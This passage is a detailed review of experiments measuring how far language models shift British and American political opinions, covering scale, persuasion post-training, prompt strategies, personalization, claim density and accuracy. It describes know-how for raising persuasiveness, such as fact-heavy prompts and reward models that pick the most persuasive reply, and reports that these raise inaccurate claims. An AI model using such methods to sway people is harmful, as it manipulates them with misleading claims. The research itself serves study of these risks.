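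In 2024, a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 pp to the effect of a written message. The 2025 slopes are not directly comparable because they measure gains per tenfold increase in compute. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute also rises tenfold, and the predicted gain from the 2025 slopes is 1.6 to 1.8 pp. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain is 3.2 to 3.7 pp. Conversation therefore benefits less from larger models than written messages do in the first case, and slightly more in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that conversation could have the greater returns, but these slopes do not establish this.

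### Two releases of GPT-4o

Study 3 included two releases of GPT-4o, from 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. The researchers assumed that OpenAI had changed only the post-training between them. The newer release was 3.50 pp more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09). It also outperformed GPT-4.5 by 1.26 pp and Grok-3 by 2.72 pp, although both were thought to be much larger models.

On the overall slope, a model with ten times the compute of the leading models of 2025 would be 1.59 pp more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute 3.19 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that the difference between the two releases was larger than either gain. They concluded that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. They introduced this conclusion with "Contrary to popular concerns" in the July 2025 preprint, but dropped the phrase from the accepted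 version and added that scale and personalization "had smaller effects".

The 3.50 pp difference between the releases is clearly larger than the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in scale. It is close to the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase, which is 3.19 pp with an interval of about 2.1 to 4.3. The slope for chat-tuned models, which isolates scale better, predicts 3.66 pp for a hundredfold increase, slightly more than the difference between the releases. The 3.50 pp figure also includes conversations in which a second model had chosen the most persuasive of several possible replies. Without these, the newer release led by 3.15 pp.

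OpenAI has not disclosed how it made either release, so more pre-training might have contributed to the 3.50 pp gain between August and March. It is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because at 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

### Newer models and the extrapolation

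Later models allow a rough check on these forecasts. Between October 2025 and May 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside GPT-4o. It again used British policy statements, three items on a 0–100 scale and conversations of two to ten turns. In its first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 pp on average, compared with the 10.6 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues had reported for the leading models of early 2025.

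On the 2025 slope, the newer models would have needed about 120 times as much compute for scale alone to produce this 3.3 pp rise. Their developers have not disclosed how much they used, and other differences between the experiments could account for much of the rise. The later researchers told every model to rely on facts and evidence, which had been the best strategy in 2025, adding 2.29 pp to the effect of a basic instruction. The earlier figure of 10.6 pp came from conversations across all eight strategies. In the later experiment, champion debaters also chose the statements, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively, and the conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes. Allowing for these differences, the newer models may be only slightly more persuasive than the best of early 2025. That would be consistent with a gain of one or two points per tenfold increase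 in compute, but better post-training would explain it equally well.

Models of the same generation also differ by developer. Chen and colleagues compared leading models from late 2025 and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less persuasive, so subtracting a fixed 2.29 pp for the strategy is only a rough correction.

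## Training and prompting models to persuade

The comparison of the two GPT-4o releases suggested that post-training can make a model much more persuasive, but it did not show how, because OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed. In Study 2, a few weeks earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues had trained models to persuade, which they call persuasion post-training, using methods they could describe and compare. Across the three studies, they also tried the simpler approaches of instructing a model to use a particular strategy and telling it about the person it was talking to.

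### Imitating successful conversations

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example conversations until its own replies resemble them. The researchers took the examples from Study 1. They first discarded conversations with the six weakest models, which had moved opinion less on average than a 200-word message by GPT-4o. For the rest, they fitted an equation that predicted each participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, their confidence in it, the issue, its importance to them, and personal details such as age, party and trust in AI.

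The researchers then looked for participants who had moved further than predicted. For example, a participant who gave a final score of 70 when the equation predicted 52 exceeded the prediction by 18 points. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations with the largest such differences, 10,302 in all. They trained on 9,270 of these and set the rest aside for testing.

A large surplus is only a rough sign of skilful persuasion, because the participant may be easily swayed or may have answered carelessly the first time. The training examples therefore probably included many ordinary conversations with receptive people.

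### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The other method left the persuading model unchanged and added a reward model, which chose among its replies by predicting how far each would shift the listener's opinion. The researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's paid service. The main text describes these as conversations with GPT-4o, but the supplement describes them as the complete chat data from Study 1, which would include conversations with twelve other models.

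The researchers cut each conversation into overlapping parts (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the reward model to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. The model also had to predict what the participant would write next, whether they would give the latest message a "thumbs up", and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These extra tasks were meant to keep it from memorising accidental features of the training data.

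Each turn of a live conversation then went as follows:

1. The participant sent a message.
2. The persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in Study 3. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.
3. The reward model read the conversation so far together with each reply and scored the reply for its likely effect.
4. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

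Choosing among replies makes hardly any difference if they are all about equally good or the reward model ranks them badly. If their quality follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical reply, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 better. Writing more replies therefore adds little after the first dozen.

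### Two Llama models in four versions

The researchers applied both methods to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a large one, Llama 3.1 405B. They tested each model in four versions: with neither method, with fine-tuning only, with the reward model only, and with both. This is a 2×2 design, which shows what each method contributes and whether the two reinforce each other. All eight versions had already received the same general chat-tuning. The conversations of 19,337 participants produced these persuasive effects, in percentage points:

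| Model | Neither method | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

The reward model added 2.32 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which was not statistically significant, and combining the two methods brought no extra benefit. One likely reason is that the reward model was trained on both successful and unsuccessful conversations and could learn what distinguished them, while the fine-tuned models were trained only on the supposed successes.

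The comparison also slightly disadvantaged fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models received only a general instruction to persuade, whereas the others also received one of eight strategy prompts. In Study 2, those prompts were on average about 0.5 pp more persuasive than just asking the model to be persuasive. Allowing for this, fine-tuning may have increased persuasion by roughly 0.7 pp, still far less than the reward model did.

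Fine-tuning worked better in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment on written messages, where it increased attitude change by 73 per cent, perhaps because their starting model was a poor persuader. Weaker models may also have gained more in the British study, where fine-tuning added an estimated 0.79 pp to the small Llama's effect and only 0.17 pp to the large one's, but both gains could be due to chance.

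The small model benefited most from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the small model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.55 pp in the same study. The small Llama with the reward model was also 1.3 pp more persuasive than the large Llama without it, although developers had used about fifty times as much computing power to pre-train the large one.

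### Where the figure of 51 per cent comes from

According to the article's abstract, post-training methods increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". The article does not specify the comparison, but the figure matches the small Llama's results (8.97 ÷ 5.93 = 1.51). It therefore describes the difference between a single 8-billion-parameter model's results with and without the reward model.

Other comparisons give much smaller percentages. The same method made the large Llama 28 per cent more persuasive and the two Llamas together about 32 per cent. The average gain for the commercial models was about 6 per cent. The same gain is also a larger percentage of a smaller starting effect. The small Llama's gain of 3.04 pp was 51 per cent of its original effect, but would have been 26 per cent of the effect of the March 2025 release of GPT-4o.

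### Smaller gains for commercial models

Many of the commercial models were closed, so the researchers could not fine-tune them as they had the Llamas. They could still ask these models for several replies and let the reward model choose. Effects without and with the reward model were:

| Model | Study | Without (pp) | With (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
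| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

On average there was no gain in Study 2 (−0.08 pp, interval −1.05 to 0.88) and a small one in Study 3 (0.80 pp, 0.33 to 1.26). The precision-weighted average across the two studies is 0.63 pp. The increase from 12 to 20 candidate replies is too small to explain much of the difference between the studies, and their intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

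Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the developers' own post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. Picking the best of several replies does help less when the replies are similar. Alternatively, the reward model may have judged unfamiliar models badly, since its training data contained no conversations with GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the newer GPT-4o. But the older GPT-4o had supplied more than half of the training conversations and still gained almost nothing, which makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

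The researchers also argued that their results understate what a reward model can do. They made all the candidate replies in a given turn follow the same strategy, to separate the benefit of the reward model from that of the prompt. If some replies told a story and others cited a statistic, for example, the reward model would have more varied replies to pick from. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

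### Eight ways to instruct a model

Changing the prompt requires no training. The researchers wrote eight prompts, seven of them based on research or practice in political persuasion, and assigned them at random. The basic prompt told the model only to "be as persuasive as you can". The last column shows effects relative to that prompt, averaged over the three studies.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Difference (pp) |
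|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, data and studies that the listener is unlikely to know | +2.29 |
| Mega | Mix and match the six other strategies in this table | +1.37 |
| Debate | Pile up different kinds of argument and rebut objections, like a professional advocate | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that the listener's community and respected people support the policy | +0.04 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy | 0 |
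| Storytelling | Tell a vivid story about a person and connect it to the policy | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out what the listener values and present the policy as serving those values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, listen and reflect the answers back before arguing | −1.53 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 pp and the basic prompt by 8.34 pp. This is a 27 per cent increase, the other figure in the abstract. (The researchers estimated the difference at 2.29 pp, but the two averages differ by 2.26 because the studies were weighted separately for each calculation.) An instruction that anyone can type thus increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did for the Llamas. It probably worked because it made models state many more factual claims, though the most persuasive models were also less accurate when they received it.

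The ranking of strategies varied. In the first conversation of Study 1, which mostly involved open models, the debate prompt did best, at 1.97 pp above the basic prompt, compared with 1.41 pp for the information prompt. The information prompt did best in all the later rounds. Much of the evidence against the two worst strategies comes from Study 3, which tested only commercial models. Deep canvassing was 3.47 pp less persuasive than the basic prompt in that study, compared with 0.69 pp less in Study 2. Moral reframing was significantly worse than the basic prompt only in Study 3.

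### Did the models really use these techniques?

Deep canvassing began as a way for people to talk with voters on their doorsteps, so its poor showing here is surprising. One explanation is that the models did not carry out the technique properly. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o read 1,000 conversations and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each strategy was present. For every prompt, the strategy the model had been told to use received the highest average rating. No humans repeated the ratings, and the researchers warned that using one AI to judge another is somewhat circular. The ratings also measure how strongly a strategy was present, not how well the model used it.

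Some techniques also change when an AI uses them. A canvasser can tell a story from their own life, but the storytelling prompt instructed the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so it had to make that person up. Deep canvassing depends on making people feel heard, but the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that people may see AI as less empathic and so respond less to such strategies.

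Deep canvassing may also have done poorly because the conversations were short. The model was supposed to understand the participant's view before it argued for anything, but the average conversation lasted only seven turns and participants could leave after two. Time spent asking questions left less time to make a case. The motivational interview that Argyle and colleagues tested, which also relied on questions and listening, did poorly too. But a language model conducted that interview as well, so their experiment cannot show whether the poor result came from the technique or from having a model use it.

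The accepted version of the article, unlike the July 2025 preprint, rightly states that these psychological strategies were less effective as the models carried them out, but not necessarily in general. To compare the techniques themselves, researchers would need to have human canvassers use the same strategies on the same issues. They would also need to measure opinions again later, because the best-known study of deep canvassing reported a lasting reduction in prejudice, whereas the prompt comparison measured opinions about policy immediately after the conversation. To predict what AI propaganda will look like, though, researchers need to know how well a technique works when a model uses it, and techniques based on listening and moral values worked poorly for the models of early 2025.

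### What a model gained from knowing its listener

Personalization, which had failed to make GPT-4's written messages more persuasive in 2024, did a little better in conversation. The researchers tried three methods:

- In Study 1, the prompt for half the participants included their initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- In Study 2, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of conversations, about half of which came with personal information.
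- In Studies 2 and 3, the reward model received personal information for half the participants and could use it to choose replies.

In Studies 2 and 3, the personal information also included participants' age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their initial opinion, and how important the issue was to them.

On average, personalization added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 pp without it. The researchers made eleven estimates, for different studies, kinds of model and training methods, and none exceeded 1 pp. The largest, 0.94 pp, was for Llama models with both fine-tuning and the reward model. Its interval reaches 1.81 pp, so the true gain could exceed 1 pp for some methods. With fine-tuning alone, personalization added almost nothing (0.02 pp).

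This result is consistent with the 2024 experiment, which was too small to detect a gain of 0.43 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that even small effects can matter when a campaign reaches many people. They also argued that the small gain supports the view that most people respond to the same arguments in much the same way, because tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments. That conclusion holds only if the models could tell from the information which arguments would suit which people, and the experiment did not test this separately.

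The comparison also leaves out much of what people mean by personalization. Even without advance information, a model read everything the participant wrote during the conversation and could respond to their particular doubts, such as a worry about heating bills. The 0.43 pp is therefore the effect of knowing a few facts beforehand, not the full effect of adapting to a person.

Those facts were also limited, since none of the three methods used a personality profile, a long message history or any memory of earlier conversations. A company whose assistant someone has used every day for a year could draw on thousands of messages about that person's work, family and fears, and the person might already trust the assistant. The researchers also assigned the issues at random, whereas a campaign could use personal data to decide whom to approach and which issue to raise. The experiments therefore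 give good reason to doubt that knowing someone's age, party and brief statement of opinion makes an AI much more persuasive, but they provide little evidence about the effects of richer data or of choosing people and issues in this way.

### Who could build a persuasive model

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the large difference between the GPT-4o releases suggested organisations with access to the best post-training could gain a considerable advantage in shaping opinion. The results for the small Llama suggested that people with little computing power could also build highly persuasive systems, without regard to the safeguards that developers place on commercial models. The researchers worried about people who want to promote radical political or religious ideologies, or to stir up unrest in rival countries.

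Part of this second conclusion is well supported. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and its developer cannot then monitor their conversations or withdraw their access. The experiment showed that a system built around this model could match a leading commercial model released seven or eight months earlier. It did not match the best ones, as GPT-4.5 was about 2.5 pp more persuasive in the same study, even without the reward model.

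But the system built on the small Llama model still depended on a large developer. The reward model, which chose every reply the participant saw, was a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. OpenAI could in principle have refused to train it or cut off access to it. Avoiding this dependence would require an open reward model, and the study did not test whether one would choose replies equally well.

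The training data would be another obstacle. The 56,283 conversations lasted about nine minutes each, which adds up to more than 8,000 hours of participants' time, and each needed a measurement of opinion before and after. The researchers have not released the raw conversations, to protect participants' privacy, so an imitator would have to collect new ones. That would probably be too expensive for a lone propagandist, though a government or a wealthy campaign could afford it.

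Models can also practise persuasion on other models instead of people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters to persuade another Llama model. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and adjusts its parameters to favour those that earn a reward. The small model became significantly more persuasive, including towards two listeners from other model families, so it had not merely learned to exploit the quirks of one listener. It remained less persuasive than the leading commercial models. However, all the listeners were models, and Anthropic had found in 2024 that models' judgments of persuasiveness corresponded poorly with people's, so the experiment does not show that the trained model would persuade humans.

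Training is unnecessary for many purposes. The information prompt gave a similar gain to training, and the commercial models in Study 3 argued for the assigned policies when the researchers asked them to. Safeguards therefore did little to prevent ordinary political persuasion in early 2025. They are more likely to matter when someone wants a model to promote violence or extremist ideas, and an open model would offer the clearest advantage there. The experiments do not show how persuasive a small trained model would be when promoting such ideas, because the 707 statements mostly concerned ordinary British policy, such as rail investment and tuition fees.

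## Why conversations full of claims persuade

Of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments, the one that instructed models to lead with facts persuaded people most. Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that factual claims account for much of the persuasion. To test this, they measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "Sweden has taxed carbon emissions since 1991" is a fact-checkable claim, and would be even if the year were wrong. "It is unfair to leave the bill to our grandchildren" does not count, because fairness can't be fact-checked.

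### Counting the claims

GPT-4o extracted the fact-checkable claims from every message that models wrote in about 91,000 persuasive conversations. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about seven for every ten messages.

To check these counts, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages by hand. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 (0.84 to 0.90), where 1 would be perfect agreement about which messages contain more claims. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers chose messages with anything from no claims to ten. Messages that differ so much are easier to rank than ordinary ones, most of which had one claim or none. All 198 also came from GPT-4o, so the check did not test how well it counts claims in messages by weaker models. A correlation also can't detect consistent overcounting.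 If GPT-4o had found twice as many claims as the humans in every message, the correlation would still be perfect, but the estimated effect of each claim would be half what it should be.

### The effect of one more claim

The researchers compared prompts, which the computer had assigned at random. For each of the eight prompts in each of the four rounds of conversations, they calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion. Comparing individual conversations would be misleading, because a curious participant who asks many questions may both receive more facts and be readier to change their mind.

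Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, or from negligible to almost perfect. The researchers estimated the slope more precisely, at 0.30 percentage points of persuasion for each additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). They had pre-registered both calculations.

Differences between models and training methods also linked more claims to greater persuasion. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. The information prompt also increased its persuasiveness more than that of the older release. The reward model, which chose the most promising of several replies, added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models and made them 2.32 pp more persuasive. In Study 3, it added only 0.32 claims per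 conversation to the commercial models and made them 0.80 pp more persuasive.

However, the reward model is weaker evidence than it looks. At 0.30 pp per claim, 1.15 extra claims should add about 0.35 pp, only 15 per cent of what the Llama models gained. Most of the gain probably came from other qualities of the chosen replies, such as better arguments or a more appealing manner.

### How much of the variation density explains

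Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in persuasion between all their experimental conditions was due to the number of claims:

1. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict the number of claims from the study, model, post-training, prompt and use of personalization.
2. They added the predicted number of claims to an equation that already used each participant's initial opinion and study to predict their final opinion.
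3. They compared the improvement with an upper bound. For this they trained another random forest to predict opinion change directly from the experimental conditions, and added its predictions to the equation as well.

By this measure, information density explained 44 per cent of the explainable variation, and 75 per cent among developer post-trained models. "Explainable" means the variation in final opinions that the experimental conditions can predict beyond what initial opinions predict. As an invented example, suppose initial opinions and the study each person took part in explain 70 per cent of all variation in final opinions, and adding the experimental conditions raises this to 71 per cent. If adding the number of claims alone raises it to 70.44 per cent, density accounts for 44 per cent of the explainable variation but less than half a per cent of the total. The result therefore helps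 explain why some conditions persuaded more than others, but does little to explain why one person changed their mind and another did not. The upper bound comes from a random forest, and if that model missed real differences between conditions, the true share is lower than 44 per cent.

The slope can be checked against the most persuasive conversations. The researchers used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations that they expected to persuade most, given the model, prompt, post-training and personalization. These contained 22.1 claims on average and moved opinion by 15.9 pp, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 pp in the average condition. The slope predicts a difference of

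(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5 pp

and the observed difference was 6.5 pp. The number of claims could therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap. But this assumes that the twentieth claim adds as much as the fifth, and it credits the claims with every other advantage of the strongest models.

### Random prompts, but not random claims

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they could show that the information prompt made models more persuasive. They could not show that the number of claims was the reason, because the prompt also told the model to act as a specialist canvasser, use analogies, correct misconceptions, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these instructions could have contributed to the effect.

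Length alone is unlikely to explain why conversations with more claims are more persuasive, although a model that states more facts usually writes more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, and claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. In the later of the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive overall than GPT-5, though it typically wrote 769 words per conversation and GPT-5 wrote 1,096.

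Apparent expertise and the quality of the arguments are harder to rule out. A model that cites several studies sounds knowledgeable, and people may trust its conclusion without remembering any of the studies. A model that looks for compelling evidence may find better arguments as well as more of them, and counting claims gives a decisive fact the same weight as a trivial one. None of these experiments varied the number of claims at random while keeping the length, sources and strength of the arguments the same, which researchers would have to do to separate these possibilities.

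### Three ways that quantity might persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* listed three possible reasons why the number of claims might matter, but its data could not distinguish between them.

Each claim may add a little to the case. If so, persuasion should keep rising as a model adds claims, at least until people stop taking them in.

Alternatively, most claims may do nothing for a given listener, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to them. If each claim has a probability *p* of being that one, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

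1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 5 per cent, 5.6 claims persuade 25 per cent of listeners, 22.1 claims persuade 68 per cent and 37 claims persuade 85 per cent. The gains shrink because earlier claims have already persuaded more of the listeners. There is some evidence of this flattening. When the institute's researchers later limited AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect fell by 4.2 pp, less than the 7.5 pp predicted by a slope of 0.30 pp per claim. But if people respond to different claims, a model given personal information about a listener should be able to choose the right one, and personalization added only 0.43 pp in 2025. This counts against the explanation unless the models could not predict from that information which claim would work.

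People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. This idea comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of how attention affects persuasion. As *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, motivated people examine the quality of arguments, while distracted people are more impressed by their number, even if the arguments are superficial. If people do this, a propagandist could become more persuasive by adding weak claims. The British participants probably paid attention, since they talked with the model for nine minutes on average, but even an attentive person may not have time to evaluate twenty claims.

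### A different result with newer models

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues, political scientists and statisticians at Yale, reported that the same information prompt had no overall advantage with seven newer models. They recruited 12,988 people through Prolific for an experiment in August 2025 and 6,157 for another in November. They assigned each participant one of two American issues, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In August the models argued against the minimum wage increase and for the tuition policy, and in November they argued against whatever view the participant already held. Most of the control group watched an unrelated video.

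The main outcome was the share of people who took the model's side afterwards. In August, AI raised this share by 13.6 percentage points on the minimum wage. A campaign video raised it by an estimated 5.9 points. Chen and colleagues' own video had failed to display, so they based this estimate on an earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the two policies than against them, but they argued for a policy only with its opponents and against it only with its supporters, so the audiences also differed.

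Half of the conversations with models used the information prompt, and the other half used a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows each prompt's effect, first on the share of people who took the model's side and then on average opinion. Chen and colleagues measured opinion on a five-point scale, converted here to 0–100 by counting each step as 25 points.

| Model | Share, plain (pp) | Share, information (pp) | Opinion, plain (pp) | Opinion, information (pp) |
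|---|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 14.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| **November 2025** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 12.5 |

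The overall result combines opposite effects in the GPT models and the rest. With the information prompt, the GPT models were less persuasive on both issues and in both directions of argument, and GPT-5 went from the most persuasive model in November to the least. Every other model shifted average opinion more with information, by about 2.5 pp on average, which is close to the 2.29 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Several of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, and excluding GPT after seeing the results is not a fair test of the prompt. Still, the figures fit the view that information usually helps and that something went wrong with GPT.

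It is not clear what went wrong. OpenAI's models had responded very well to the information prompt in early 2025, when it helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than the older GPT-4o. But the two prompts in the Yale experiments differed in more than information. Only the plain prompt asked for concise replies, and only the information prompt told the model to hide its goal. GPT-5 wrote far more than the other models, so without an instruction to be brief, it may have given people too much detail. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they had lost the conversations with GPT-4.1 to a technical fault.

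The researchers examined what the models wrote in November. GPT-5 mini compared samples of conversations and suggested strategies that might explain the differences in persuasion. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten of these strategies, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. The information prompt raised GPT-5's score for sources, evidence and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8, so the model had followed the instruction. But it also asked fewer questions about the participant (4.0 to 2.8), made fewer moral appeals (3.0 to 2.2) and hedged more (3.1 to 3.6). Any of these changes could have offset a benefit from the added facts.

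Across all conversations, use of evidence was almost unrelated to opinion change. Each additional point on the evidence rating was associated with a shift of 0.007 on the five-point opinion scale (−0.013 to 0.026). This result adds little to the comparison of prompts, because the prompt caused most of the differences in the rating. The rating also stops at 5, so it can't distinguish ten claims from forty and is not a direct test of information density.

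Urging people to act, for example by contacting their representatives, was the strategy most strongly associated with persuasion, at 0.379 per point. But the model may have urged people to act because they already agreed with it. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues published, the model urged action only after the participant had agreed. The researchers warned that such associations are not evidence of cause and effect.

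Chen and colleagues suggested that the choice of models explained much of their disagreement with earlier work. They also questioned an experiment in *Nature* in which Lin and colleagues had forbidden models to use facts, because such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. But newer models do sometimes benefit from the information prompt. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In their first experiment, the prompt increased support for petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better than the other prompts at getting people to sign.

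## The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

If models persuade mainly by making many factual claims, the accuracy of those claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore checked every claim they had counted, and found that the prompt and training methods that increased persuasion most also made models less accurate.

### How an AI checked the claims

When GPT-4o extracted the claims, it left out anything obvious or widely known. In April and May 2025, a version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. A model's accuracy is the percentage of claims in a conversation that were accurate, averaged over its conversations that contained at least one claim.

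To test the checker, the two professionals who had counted the claims in 198 messages also scored those claims for accuracy. The average of their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 (0.79 to 0.88). Each professional's scores correlated with the model's (0.69 and 0.84) at least as strongly as with the other professional's (0.67).

This is encouraging, but the sample has the same limits as for the counts. Every message came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and accuracy varied more widely than in typical messages. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the checker judged other models, including the later ones that made two or three times as many claims.

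Using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI models is another weakness, since it might rate text like its own too highly. This bias can't explain the main results, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, were among those whose accuracy fell most. It could, however, have made xAI's Grok-3 look worse by comparison.

Obscure claims may be a more serious problem. The information prompt called for unfamiliar facts, which are harder to confirm online. If the checker gave low scores to true claims that it couldn't confirm, its scores overstate how much the prompt reduced accuracy.

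The share of claims counted as inaccurate also depends on the cut-off at 50. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, used the same cut-off on 12,681 claims. It classified 545 (4.3 per cent) as inaccurate, but 284 of those had scored exactly 50. Counting these as accurate would have cut the inaccurate share to 2.1 per cent. In the British studies, the comparisons between prompts and models look much the same when the researchers use average scores instead of the cut-off. The number of inaccurate claims in a conversation is less certain, and "inaccurate" includes claims that are doubtful or half true.

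The checker judged each claim separately. If a model argued for lower immigration by citing only the year with the most arrivals, its claim would count as accurate even if it gave a false impression of the trend. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure selective use of true facts, a common way to mislead people in politics.

### More claims, lower accuracy

Across the three studies, 81 per cent of claims were accurate and the average accuracy score was 77. The information prompt reduced accuracy for every leading model in Study 3. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the other seven prompts first, then the figure for the information prompt.

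| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (%) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

In Study 2, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent with the information prompt. These figures are much lower than the same model's in Study 3. The older GPT-4o also scored about 9 percentage points lower in Study 2, although both studies used the same 697 statements and eight prompts. The checking procedure probably explains some of this difference, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that GPT-4.5 was no more accurate than the small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. That was true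 in Study 2, where the two scored 70 and 71 per cent, but GPT-4.5 scored 81 per cent in Study 3.

Training had mixed effects on accuracy. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 release but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but reduced their accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which had not significantly increased persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points. One possible reason is that about three-quarters of the conversations eligible for this training came from the older GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models. The Llama models may have learned from these conversations to make factual claims more cautiously.

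### The most persuasive conversations

The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive give an idea of what a determined propagandist could achieve. Each prediction came from a model fitted to other conversations, so a conversation could not be selected just because its participant's views happened to change a lot.

Their average effect of 15.9 pp rose to 26.1 pp among participants who had initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 15.2 pp for such participants across all conversations. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that 29.7 per cent of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average. Multiplying these shares by the number of claims per conversation gives the number of inaccurate ones:

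22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 in the most persuasive conversations

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 in the average conversation

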